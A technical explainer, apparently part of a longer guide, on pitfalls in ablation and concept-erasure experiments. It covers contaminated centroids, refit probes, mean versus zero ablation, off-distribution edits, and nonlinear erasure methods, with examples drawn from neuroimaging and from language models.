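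Breathing and other bodily processes affect the fMRI signal all over the brain. To remove these effects, many researchers use global signal regression. They average the time series of all voxels and subtract from each voxel's series the multiple of this average that fits it best. This is projection removal with a centroid computed from every item in the comparison.

After this step, researchers found two large networks whose activity seemed to rise and fall in opposition. One is the default mode network, which is more active at rest than during tasks, and the other is more active during tasks that demand attention. Murphy, Birn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, showed that the procedure itself creates negative correlations. Their proof is the argument from the toy calculation applied to time series:

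1. The multiples that the regression subtracts average exactly 1 over all voxels.
2. The corrected series therefore add up to zero at every moment.
3. The seed's dot products with all the other voxels must then add up to minus its dot product with itself, which is a negative number.

If some voxels correlate positively with the seed, others must correlate negatively to balance them. In 1,000 simulations with two series each, the correlation after the correction was −1 every time. With three series, the seed's two correlations summed to −1.02 on average. The formula −1/(n − 1) gives −1 for two series and −0.5 per correlation for three.

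Murphy and colleagues also state that the correlations must sum to zero or less, which is slightly too strong. A correlation divides each dot product by the variability of the voxel, so many quiet voxels with positive correlations can outweigh a few strongly varying ones with negative correlations. Murphy and Fox, who had taken opposite sides, are more careful in their later paper, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (2017). They state that the coefficients from regressing each voxel on the seed average exactly zero, while the correlations are only approximately centred on zero.

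The formula −1/(n − 1) assumes that all pairs are equally similar. Its value is negligible with tens of thousands of voxels, but the actual error can be larger because large parts of the brain fluctuate together, so the voxels behave more like a small number of large units. Murphy and colleagues scanned twelve resting adults, with a seed in the default mode network. Before the correction, at most 0.59% of the voxels in any one person had a clearly negative correlation with the seed. Afterwards the average was 5.11%. In one of their simulations, a strong oscillation in 10 of 100 series gave the other 90, which did not contain it, an average correlation of about −0.3 with the oscillation. Similarly, a large group of sentences offers less protection than its size suggests if many of them are near-copies of each other.

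In *Trouble at Rest*, Saad, Gotts and colleagues (2012) compared removing a contaminated average with removing a disjoint one, using a simulated brain with three unrelated regions and a background fluctuation that affected everything. When they removed the average signal from an area outside the three regions, each region correlated only with itself, as it should. When they instead removed the average of the whole brain (global signal regression), the regions became negatively correlated. In another simulation, two groups of people differed only in whether two regions were connected. After global signal regression, the groups differed in every region and every connection.

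Nobody can mark out an area of a real brain that contains only the background. Saad and colleagues give this as the reason researchers use the global average instead. Language researchers have an easier task because they can always write more sentences.

The proof did not end the dispute over the two opposed networks. Murphy and Fox agree that the mathematics guarantees a mixture of positive and negative values in each person, but not where in the brain the negative values fall, whether they fall in the same places in different people, or whether they are statistically significant across a group. Some studies have found negative correlations without global signal regression, for instance after correcting for bodily noise by other means or after giving people caffeine. Murphy and Fox conclude that it is hard to tell which negative correlations in real scans are artefacts, because there is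 no independent standard to check them against. They also list benefits of global signal regression, such as removing some effects of head movement.

Similarly, a contaminated ablation of sentences forces the average similarity within groups to fall, so the fall is not evidence of anything. A consistent pattern in which similarity falls more for particular pairs than for others could still be informative, although a clean experiment would show it better.

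### Decoding below chance

Contamination can also affect probes. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, used brain scans from 217 people to try to predict whether each person was a man or a woman, without relying on men's larger average brain size. A common way to exclude brain size is to predict each voxel's value from brain size with linear regression, subtract the prediction, and train and test a classifier on the remainder.

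Snoek and colleagues found that when they fitted this regression on all 217 people at once, the classifier often did significantly worse than chance. This happened in every analysis of white matter and in some analyses of grey matter. A classifier with no information should be right about half the time, so a score reliably below that points to a fault in the method. In simulated data without any signal, accuracy fell further the more features there were and the more strongly the unwanted variable correlated with the property being predicted. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, accuracy was 0%.

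A classifier can get every held-out item wrong. With a perfect correlation, the regression makes the two class means identical. If we take this common mean as the origin, each class sums to zero. When we hold out one item x from a class of n items, the remaining items therefore sum to −x, and their mean is −x/(n − 1). The mean of the other class is still 0. Because x is closer to 0 than to a point on the opposite side of 0, a classifier that assigns each item to the nearest class mean will put x in the wrong class. The same happens when any other item is held out.

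Snoek and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of correlations. Removing the unwanted variable from the whole dataset leaves the features less correlated with the target than they would be by chance. A feature that happens to correlate positively with the target in the training data therefore tends to correlate negatively with it in the test data.

The calculation applies directly to mean projection and LEACE, which both make the class means equal on the data used to fit them. Fitting either method on all the sentences, then training a new probe on some of them and testing it on the rest, can give accuracy below chance. A mild version of this error is more misleading than an extreme one, because if a little of the property survives the removal, the bias can pull the accuracy down to exactly 50% and make the removal look perfect.

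Snoek and colleagues suggest that a bias like this could explain a published result. The researchers in that study removed differences in reaction time with a regression fitted on the whole dataset. In many voxels, they could then no longer decode which of two rules a person was following. A later study controlled for reaction time in a different way and found that the rules could be decoded in many areas.

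The solution is to estimate the regression from the training data alone and apply it unchanged to the test data, repeating this for every split. With this change, accuracy on the simulated data without signal returned to chance. On the real scans, accuracy was lower than without correction but still significantly above chance, as one would expect if brain size explains only some of the difference between the sexes. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, also uses this procedure to remove the effect of name length.

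Snoek and colleagues also tried balancing the sample by discarding people until brain size and sex were no longer significantly correlated, which left 117 of the 217 people in the grey-matter data. Accuracy rose in many of the analyses, although it should have fallen because the classifier had less data and could no longer use brain size. The discarded people were mostly those who were hard to classify. In a simulation that the researchers chose because it showed the effect clearly, the classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded items and 20% of the retained ones.

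Balancing nouns and verbs for frequency by discarding words may leave words that are unusually easy to classify. Snoek and colleagues extend this warning to samples balanced before data are collected, but their experiments tested only balancing by discarding. Choosing balanced sentences from the start remains reasonable.

### Preventing and measuring the error

The main safeguard is to build the removed direction from items that take no part in the later comparison. For a probe, this means fitting the removal on the training sentences only. For a comparison of neighbourhoods, it means leaving both the sentence itself and all its possible neighbours out of its centroid. Near-copies must be left out too, because projecting out a light rewording of a neighbour does almost the same damage as projecting out the neighbour. The unrelated vocabulary of the syntax twins is also useful for this reason.

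A researcher without a second set of sentences can split the existing set into two halves, each with members of every group. The centroids of each half define the directions removed from the other, so every sentence can be used in the comparison. Both sentences in a compared pair have to come from the same half. If A and B are in different halves, A loses a direction that B helped to define, which contaminates the cosine between them again.

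Splitting a group halves the number of sentences per centroid, which increases the shared noise. In the toy model, a group of ten split into halves of five has an error of 0.14, whereas using ten outside items would have kept it to 0.08. Writing more sentences is therefore worthwhile when groups are small, but beyond some number it stops helping. When Acevedo and colleagues varied the number of translations in the semantic centroid from one to six, the effect of the removal did not change significantly between four and six.

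Subtracting the average of all vectors before building the centroids also reduces the shared noise. In the toy model, this removes g and leaves only each item's own noise. A disjoint centroid of an arbitrary group is then orthogonal to every vector in the comparison, so removing it correctly changes nothing. Even after centring, removing a centroid built from the whole group still produces a cosine of −1/(n − 1). Acevedo and colleagues centred their vectors this way for their probes.

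Finally, a researcher can measure the error by shuffling the template labels among the sentences, keeping the group sizes the same, and then building and removing new centroids. The sentences in each group no longer share a template, so any effect comes from the procedure. This check is useful even with disjoint centroids. In the toy model, removing disjoint centroids of meaningless groups lowers the cosine between strangers from 0.5 to 0.02, because every centroid contains the common part g. A researcher who saw only that fall could easily mistake it for the removal of a property.

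Acevedo and colleagues ran a related control in which they removed each sentence's component along the centroid of another, randomly chosen template. This shows how much the result depends on matching each sentence with its own template. But sentences in the same group may lose different directions in this control, so it doesn't reproduce the noise they share in the main experiment. Shuffling the labels does reproduce that noise, so the difference between the real and shuffled runs better estimates the effect of removing the template's centroid.

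## Applying the removal without adding an effect

Removing a property from a representation takes only a few lines of code, but that code can also change the representation in unrelated ways. It may subtract too much, insert a value that never occurs in the network's normal operation, use a badly rescaled direction, or edit a different vector from the one the probe was trained on.

### Subtracting a vector instead of projecting it out

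Subtracting a centroid c from x gives the same result as projecting c out of x only when x·c = |c|². If x has only a small component along c, subtraction leaves a component in the opposite direction.

Acevedo and colleagues tried both operations on DeepSeek-V3's vectors for English sentences and their paraphrases, using the vector of each sentence's Spanish translation. In the first layers, the English vectors had almost no component along the Spanish one, so projecting it out barely changed the similarity between sentences and paraphrases. Subtracting the Spanish vector made the sentences and paraphrases much more similar.

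Let the sentence be (1, 0, 0), the paraphrase (0, 1, 0) and the translation (0, 0, 1). The two English vectors have a cosine of 0, and projecting out the translation leaves them as they are. Subtracting it gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 1/2. In general,

(x − c)·(y − c) = x·y − x·c − y·c + |c|²,

so if neither x nor y has anything in common with c, subtraction adds |c|² to their dot product.

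The error also affects the similarity measure, even though that measure uses only neighbourhoods. Subtracting each pair's own translation from both of its members gives both sets some of the pattern of distances among the Spanish sentences. The effect was smaller with the full semantic centroid of six translations. One likely reason is that averaging shortens the vector. The average of six orthogonal unit vectors has a squared length of 1/6, and subtracting it in the example would give a cosine of 1/7.

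Subtracting centroids can cause the opposite error to neighbour contamination. Similarity could remain or even rise after the subtraction, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not encode meaning along the centroid directions.

### Setting the component to zero or to its average

Projection sets the component along v to zero, which may be a very unusual value. Suppose that every representation has the form (10, s), where s is 1 or −1, and that a later unit computes max(0, a + b − 10) from a vector (a, b). The unit outputs 1 when s = 1 and 0 when s = −1. The first coordinate is always 10, so it carries no information. But projecting it out leaves (0, s), so the unit outputs 0 in both cases and the network can no longer use s, even though the representation still contains it.

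The 10 acts as a bias, a constant that a network adds to a sum. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, warn that zeroing such a component can greatly increase the error and so make an uninformative direction look important. Their paper is about reading a model's provisional predictions from its intermediate layers. In its ablations, they set the component to its average over a dataset instead:

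x′ = x + P(x̄ − x).

Here x̄ is the average representation and P is the projection onto the removed directions. For a single direction v of length one, the formula becomes x′ = x − ((x − x̄)·v)v. In the example the average component is 10, so the removal correctly changes nothing.

Zeroing and averaging delete the same information. Their results differ by (x̄·v)v, which is the same for every input, so a new linear probe can do equally well on either. If zeroing damages the network and averaging doesn't, the damage came from removing that constant. LEACE subtracts the mean first, so it also preserves the average.

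How much the choice matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an experiment that used both methods to switch off the 1% of units most closely associated with a grammatical phenomenon. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero.

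Zeroing also did more harm in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which looked for small parts of a model that can perform a task alone. When zeros replaced the outputs of discarded components, the model needed more of its remaining components to work well. According to the paper, this is because all components add to the same running sum, so losing the usual output of an irrelevant component can disturb the relevant ones.

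In an older paper on images, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found the opposite. They ablated growing numbers of feature maps, grids of units that respond to the same pattern across an image. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages, probably because the units in this network replace negative values with zero. If a unit outputs 0 for nine images and 10 for the tenth, its usual value is 0, and its average is 1, which it never outputs.

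Averages can be unusual in language models too. If the component along v is near 3 for nouns and near −3 for verbs, its average may be near 0, a value that no word has. Resampling avoids this by copying the component from another, randomly chosen input. But the network then receives wrong information about the property instead of none, which may do more harm. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that keeps the model's error lowest, so any remaining damage cannot be due to a poor choice of constant.

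Averaging and resampling delete what varies across a reference dataset and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. For example, if every sentence in the dataset is a statement, the information that marks them as statements survives. Since no replacement is neutral in every model, it makes sense to try more than one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros in its experiments and repeated the main ones with averages as a check.

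### Rescaling a probe's direction

Researchers often standardise representations before training a probe, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised vectors, and dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation converts them to weights for the original vectors. Jiang notes that without this conversion, the projection removes a different direction from the one the probe used, but that the conversion also gives great weight to coordinates that hardly vary.

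Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a probe trained on the standardized coordinates gives them equal weights, (1, 1). For the original vectors, the weights are (0.1, 10), which point almost entirely along the second coordinate. The variance of the data along this direction, scaled to length one, is about 0.02, compared with an average of about 50 along a random direction. Removing the probe's direction therefore hardly changes the representations, and a small effect on the network is no evidence that the network ignores the property.

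Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions at the same layer. In most of the tests, the probe's direction had tens of times as much. The exception was a pretrained Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. Jiang had trained it further on Parity, the task of reading a string of 0s and 1s and tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Here the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing a larger set of directions eliminated most of the model's ability to do the task. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three.

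Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix, as described in the section on choosing a direction, also helps here. It turns (0.1, 10) into (10, 0.1), which points along the coordinate that varies. The difference in class means does not have this problem, provided the researcher computes it from the original vectors.

### Reading one vector and editing another

A probe and an ablation should use the same vector, but some software does not return that vector directly. Jiang uses the vector that leaves each block (a layer of the network), after the block has added its output to the running sum. A Mamba block returns its own output and the earlier sum separately, so the researcher has to add them. Storing only the earlier sum gives the representation from one block too early. In Jiang's measurements, the earlier sum differed from the correct vector by 31% of its length in the middle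 of the network and by more than 90% at either end.

A different error can arise with Pythia, a family of transformers. The standard option for saving its representations returns the vector before each block, then a final vector. This final vector has already passed through layer normalisation, which rescales it, so it differs from the last block's output. Jiang had to abandon one comparison at the last layer of Pythia-160M because the probe used the normalised vector while the ablation edited the unnormalised one.

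These mistakes cause no error message. The ablation still produces a number, which may be small only because the removed direction belongs to another vector. Jiang avoids this by using the same code for reading and editing. A simple test is to read the vector back after the edit, using the code that supplied the probe's inputs, and check that its component along v has the intended value.

Even with the right vector, the choice of layer can be arbitrary. In a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, every type of network Jiang tested had two to four consecutive layers where a probe was 100% accurate. For a small Mamba model, the "best" layer was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Removing the direction at one of these layers reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 12–14%, while removing it at the other did not reduce it at all. Averaging the runs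 would have made this effect of layer choice look like a difference between the trained models. Jiang now takes the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

### Representations the network never produces

When a researcher puts edited vectors back into a running network, the later layers may receive inputs unlike any in training. Some of this difference is unavoidable. For example, every English word in a sentence has a part of speech, so a representation with no trace of one is abnormal.

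Other kinds of edits have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods of replacing or shifting part of a representation all produced vectors outside the normal distribution. Resampling a component can do this even though it uses only natural values. Suppose the normal representations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it.

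An abnormal vector is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues worry about edits that activate a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a unit computes max(0, a + b − c − d) from a representation (a, b, c, d). The unit outputs 0 for all four natural inputs, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) in class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) in class B. Adding the difference in class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to (0, 0, 1, 0) makes the unit output 0.5, which alone switches the network's answer from B to A. The edit has the expected result, but through a unit that plays no part in the network's normal decisions.

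Projection removal can activate the same unit. The third coordinate is 1 for every input, so it carries no information. Projecting it out sets it to zero, which turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0) and raises the unit's output from 0 to 1. Replacing the coordinate with its average changes nothing, because the average is also 1.

Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so they recommend testing edits in several contexts. They reduced the problem by training their edits to stay close to natural representations, which did not make the edits less successful in a 7-billion-parameter model. But they caution that an edit closer to natural representations may still activate a hidden pathway.

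Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that an edited representation's distance from normal ones is a poor warning that the edit worked through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and then made edits meant to change an answer, for instance from "he" to "she". The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. If each such edit is paired with a genuine success, a good warning score would be higher for the edit that used a planted pathway in nearly every pair, and a random score would be higher in half. On the pronoun task, two measures of distance were higher in only 21–46% of pairs. Edits that used a planted pathway tended to stay closer to normal than genuine successes, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

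Testing later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later unit back into its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. More of it disappeared for the wrong-pathway edit in 82–100% of pairs when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. The test was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. In that case, the wrong-pathway edit scored higher in 39–70% of pairs in the three larger models.

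In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on out-of-range units. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such units. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because the same test missed at least 97% of the planted cases in which each unit was in range and only the combination was abnormal.

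Liu and Chen did not test removals, which usually aim to make a model fail rather than change its answer. But a researcher could run a similar check after a removal by forcing the later units back into their normal ranges and seeing whether accuracy recovers. If it does, abnormal activity probably caused part of the drop. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the units' combined activity may still be abnormal and forcing them into range can itself disturb the network.

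## Checking that the property is gone

The property can remain in the representation even after the projection is applied correctly. Rerunning the original probe cannot reveal this, because the probe makes the same prediction for every input once its direction has been removed.

The refit test trains a new probe instead:

1. Choose the direction using the training items only, and remove it from the training and test vectors.
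2. Train a new probe from scratch on the ablated training vectors, with the same settings as the original.
3. Measure its accuracy on the ablated test vectors.
4. Compare this with the original probe's accuracy before the removal, and with the best guess that someone could make without the vectors.

In Jiang's example h = (y, y), the new probe finds the second copy of y after the projection removes the first. Task accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, but neither result shows whether the network could do its task without y.

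### Gender in a word's neighbours

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gave evidence that removing one direction can leave a property easy to recover. Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected a gender direction out of the vectors for neutral words, so that "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest male associations before the removal and the 500 with the strongest female ones, and sorted their ablated vectors into two groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm that uses no labels. The groups matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%.

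Projecting out one direction hardly changes the similarity of most pairs of words, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's neighbours had male associations. After the removal, this count had a correlation of 0.686 with the word's original component along the gender direction, compared with 0.741 before.

Much of the remaining information was linear. With two groups, k-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the groups is flat. A linear classifier could therefore have separated those 1,000 words with at least 92.5% accuracy, and a linear refit test would have exposed the problem.

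Here the neighbours were evidence that the removal was weaker than it looked. This is easy to confuse with neighbour contamination, which distorts the measurement and makes a removal look stronger than it is. In this case, the neighbours were not used to build the gender direction, which came from explicitly gendered pairs such as "she" and "he". Gonen and Goldberg left such words out of the vocabulary for these tests.

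### The refit test in running networks

Jiang applied the refit test to networks trained on three artificial tasks, each of which requires tracking a state through a sequence:

- In Parity, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- In S3, each token swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the state is their current order, one of six.
- In Dyck, the tokens are two types of brackets, and the state is the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

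The networks had four layers and 128 coordinates per token. They used five designs: the transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each design on each task from four random starting points (seeds), for a total of 60 networks.

Removing the probe's direction left the state almost as easy to predict as before. In the first layer of a transformer trained on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the removal and 1.000 for a new probe trained afterwards. In the last layer of a Mamba trained on Parity, the accuracies were 0.987 and 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. The two exceptions were Mamba networks trained on Parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. With more than two classes, a probe uses several directions, and a new probe could still predict the state after all of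 them were removed.

The networks' own performance gave a misleading picture. Removing one direction cost the Dyck transformer close to a third of its task accuracy, but cost the networks at most 4.9% on Parity and S3. The usual reading would be that the first network needed the information and the others did not, although the information was still there in all of them. (An appendix to the paper gives larger single-direction drops on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, without explaining the difference.)

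Jiang then ran INLP until no new probe beat chance, or until 100 of the 128 directions were gone. The paper reports relative drops:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

A fall in accuracy from 100% to 75% on Parity, where chance is 50%, is a relative drop of 0.5. In nine of the ten combinations of design and task on Parity and S3, the average relative drop was now between 0.78 and 0.98. Removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that representations that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed account for most of the task performance.

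The table shows six of the ten combinations, with averages over four seeds.

| Task and design | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| S3, LSTM | 100 | 0.561 (0.167) | 0.925 | 0.000 |
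| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 0.464 | 0.000 |

The conclusion is best supported for Mamba-2, where the new probes fell almost to chance. In 12 of the 15 combinations across all three tasks, at least some of the networks reached the limit of 100 directions first. In one extreme case, the LSTM on Parity, a new probe still predicted the state with 86% accuracy, yet the network had lost over 96% of its accuracy above chance. This drop shows that the LSTM depended on something in the removed directions. By Jiang's own argument, it doesn't show that the LSTM needed the parity information, because most of that information was still available.

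The Dyck results are even harder to interpret. Every design reached the limit of 100 directions, and the new probes were still right 31–45% of the time. Jiang sets chance at 9.1%, or one in eleven, but guessing the depth from the position in the string alone gives about 24%, so some of the probes' accuracy may come from position. Removing 100 random directions also did serious damage, with relative drops of 0.31–0.64. Jiang therefore compares the networks after 32 directions, where the transformer's relative drop was 0.83, compared with only 0.04 for random directions. But the depth was at least as easy to decode at that stage as at the end, so this comparison too measures sensitivity to the removed directions.

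Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity and Dyck. Both have 768 coordinates. The limit was 256 directions, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. On Parity, the relative drop averaged 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, against 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. Jiang treats these as lower bounds on the drop that complete removal would cause. Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity and 0.40 for the small Mamba in the table. With four seeds each, Jiang relies on the overall pattern rather than any one average.

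On Dyck, both pretrained models had their most accurate probe at the last layer, but removing a probe's single direction caused the largest drop four layers earlier. For Mamba, the relative drop was 0.46 at that earlier layer and less than 0.01 at the last. Because information about depth survives such a removal, the comparison shows where the models are fragile but does not show where they need that information.

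### A solved task without a decodable state

After INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer of one small Mamba network trained on Parity, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, which is essentially chance. The network still solved the task as well as before. This result occurred nowhere else in the experiments.

It would be wrong to conclude that the network did not use parity, since it has to output parity. At an early layer, the vectors would still contain the individual 0s and 1s, so later layers could count them again, which would explain the result. After the last layer, networks of this kind usually have only a normalisation step and a linear output layer, which work on one token's vector at a time and so cannot count across tokens. If the removal worked as described, the ablated vector must still have contained parity in a form that these steps could use but Jiang's probe could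 not find.

Jiang offers no mechanism, but normalisation could be one. Suppose that even strings produce the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) equally often, and odd strings produce (2, 1) and (2, −1) equally often. Both classes have the mean (2, 0), so a logistic regression probe can do no better than a constant guess. Dividing each vector by its length turns both even vectors into (1, 0) and the odd ones into about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45). A threshold of 0.95 on the first coordinate now separates the classes perfectly. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Jiang's network.

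### What nonlinear probes recover

A passed linear refit test therefore leaves open whether the property survives in a nonlinear form. Checking this requires training a nonlinear probe on the ablated vectors, where the linear information is gone. On the intact vectors, a nearly perfect linear probe leaves a nonlinear one little room to improve, even if the property is also encoded nonlinearly. Jiang's finding that a small nonlinear network beat the linear probe by at most 0.75 percentage points at the key layers therefore doesn't rule out a nonlinear trace.

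One way to remove nonlinear information is to make it linear first. Suppose that positive items lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative items at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two classes have the same mean, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for every positive item and −1 for every negative one. A kernel method in effect adds such products to the vector as extra features, then searches for a direction in the enlarged space.

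In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors this way. After deleting a direction in the enlarged space, they had to return to ordinary vectors, but often no ordinary vector has exactly the required features. In the example, two coordinates of 1 cannot have a product of 0. They therefore trained a network to find vectors whose features were close to the required ones.

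The removal worked only against the kind of classifier it was designed for. Before the removal, every classifier predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers using the same kernel and settings as the removal fell to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. With a polynomial kernel, accuracy fell to 59%, but a classifier using different settings for that kernel still reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the removal used. It also reached 97% after a linear removal, which had lowered a linear classifier to 54%. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues concluded that completely removing a nonlinearly encoded concept was still an open problem.

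### When the probe is at fault

A probe can also fail because it was trained badly. Jiang found that too strong a penalty on large weights reduced a linear probe's accuracy at one layer from 97.8% to 41.8%, even though nothing had been removed from the representation. If this drop had appeared only after an ablation, the ablation would have seemed successful.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports such a case, from an attempt to remove gender from representations of biographies. Afterward, small neural networks predicted gender only at chance, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel was about 80% accurate. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had still been present in a form that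 was hard to learn from.

Akbari and colleagues train ten nonlinear probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and report the highest accuracy among them. They also check whether a flexible probe can fit its own training data. A probe that scores at chance on new items may have memorised the training items without finding a general rule. If it cannot fit the training items either, the classes probably overlap, which is stronger evidence of removal.

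Some transformations lower a probe's accuracy without deleting anything. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested MiMiC, a method that changes a concept by matching the mean and covariance of one group of vectors to those of another. New probes classified prompts as toxic or non-toxic with 86.8% accuracy on the untouched vectors and 71.3% after MiMiC. But MiMiC's transformation has an exact inverse, and after Simai and colleagues applied that inverse, new probes reached 84.9%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) criticises several earlier nonlinear methods for learning functions that are invertible in principle and only become nearly non-invertible during training. An orthogonal projection has no inverse, so it deletes something, but the property may still be recoverable without the deleted component.

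### Nonlinear removal as an ablation

Newer methods come closer to complete nonlinear removal. *MANCE* describes IGBP, which repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the representations towards its decision boundary, where the probe cannot tell the classes apart. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, does not depend on a particular probe. It trains a small network to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the representation and the property are independent. On three datasets, probes could still predict gender or race after the best earlier methods, with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above that of always guessing the majority class. Obliviator brought their accuracy close to that baseline.

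Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder. An encoder turns the representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the representation from the code and the property's label, so the code doesn't need to contain the label. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises dependence between the code and the label, again measured by HSIC. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the label, the code keeps everything except the property, but they don't show that training will ever reach these conditions. The proof also assumes that the property is independent of all the other information.

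In practice, the removal was almost, but not fully, complete. On biographies, three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender with 54.3–56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. On tweets labelled by dialect, a neural network reached 52.9% and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common dialect.

Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a probe. They computed HSIC between the codes and the true labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values arise by chance. If the codes were independent of the labels, about one test in 20 would wrongly detect dependence. On the same tweets, none of 20 tests detected dependence with 1,000 tweets per test, four did with 2,000, and thirteen did with 5,000. Someone who used only 1,000 tweets per test could therefore have wrongly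 reported complete removal.

These methods are difficult to use for ablations because the later layers need a vector of the kind they normally receive. *MANCE* points out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input. The autoencoder's code must first be decoded, which requires a label and so puts some value of the property back. The reconstruction also has errors. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final representations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones, the perplexity of its text (a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model) rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the vectors without changing the property caused similar damage, so in an ablation such a collapse would not be evidence about the property. Using a code of 2,048 numbers lowered the perplexity to 10.9.

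No method can completely remove a property while keeping other information that predicts it. If a representation identifies the word "observe", a sufficiently powerful probe can predict that it is a verb, even if nothing else in the vector marks its part of speech. Removing all information about part of speech would therefore also remove much of the word's identity. Similarly, Simai and colleagues found that a prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so removing toxicity completely would require removing information about topic. A nonlinear probe that succeeds after a removal may be using a surviving copy of the property or computing it from information the researcher wanted to keep.

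### What a passed refit test supports

If a new, properly trained linear probe does no better on held-out data than always guessing the most common class, the researcher may say that probes of this kind, trained on this much data, cannot recover the property from this layer. But with 1,000 balanced test items, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 51% is compatible with both complete removal and a small remainder.

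If the network's performance hardly changes after such a removal, the network does not need the property in linearly decodable form at that layer. It may still use a nonlinear trace of the property or recompute it in a later layer. If performance falls sharply, no linear copies remain to complicate the result, but the fall may still come from losing other information that the projection removed along with the property.

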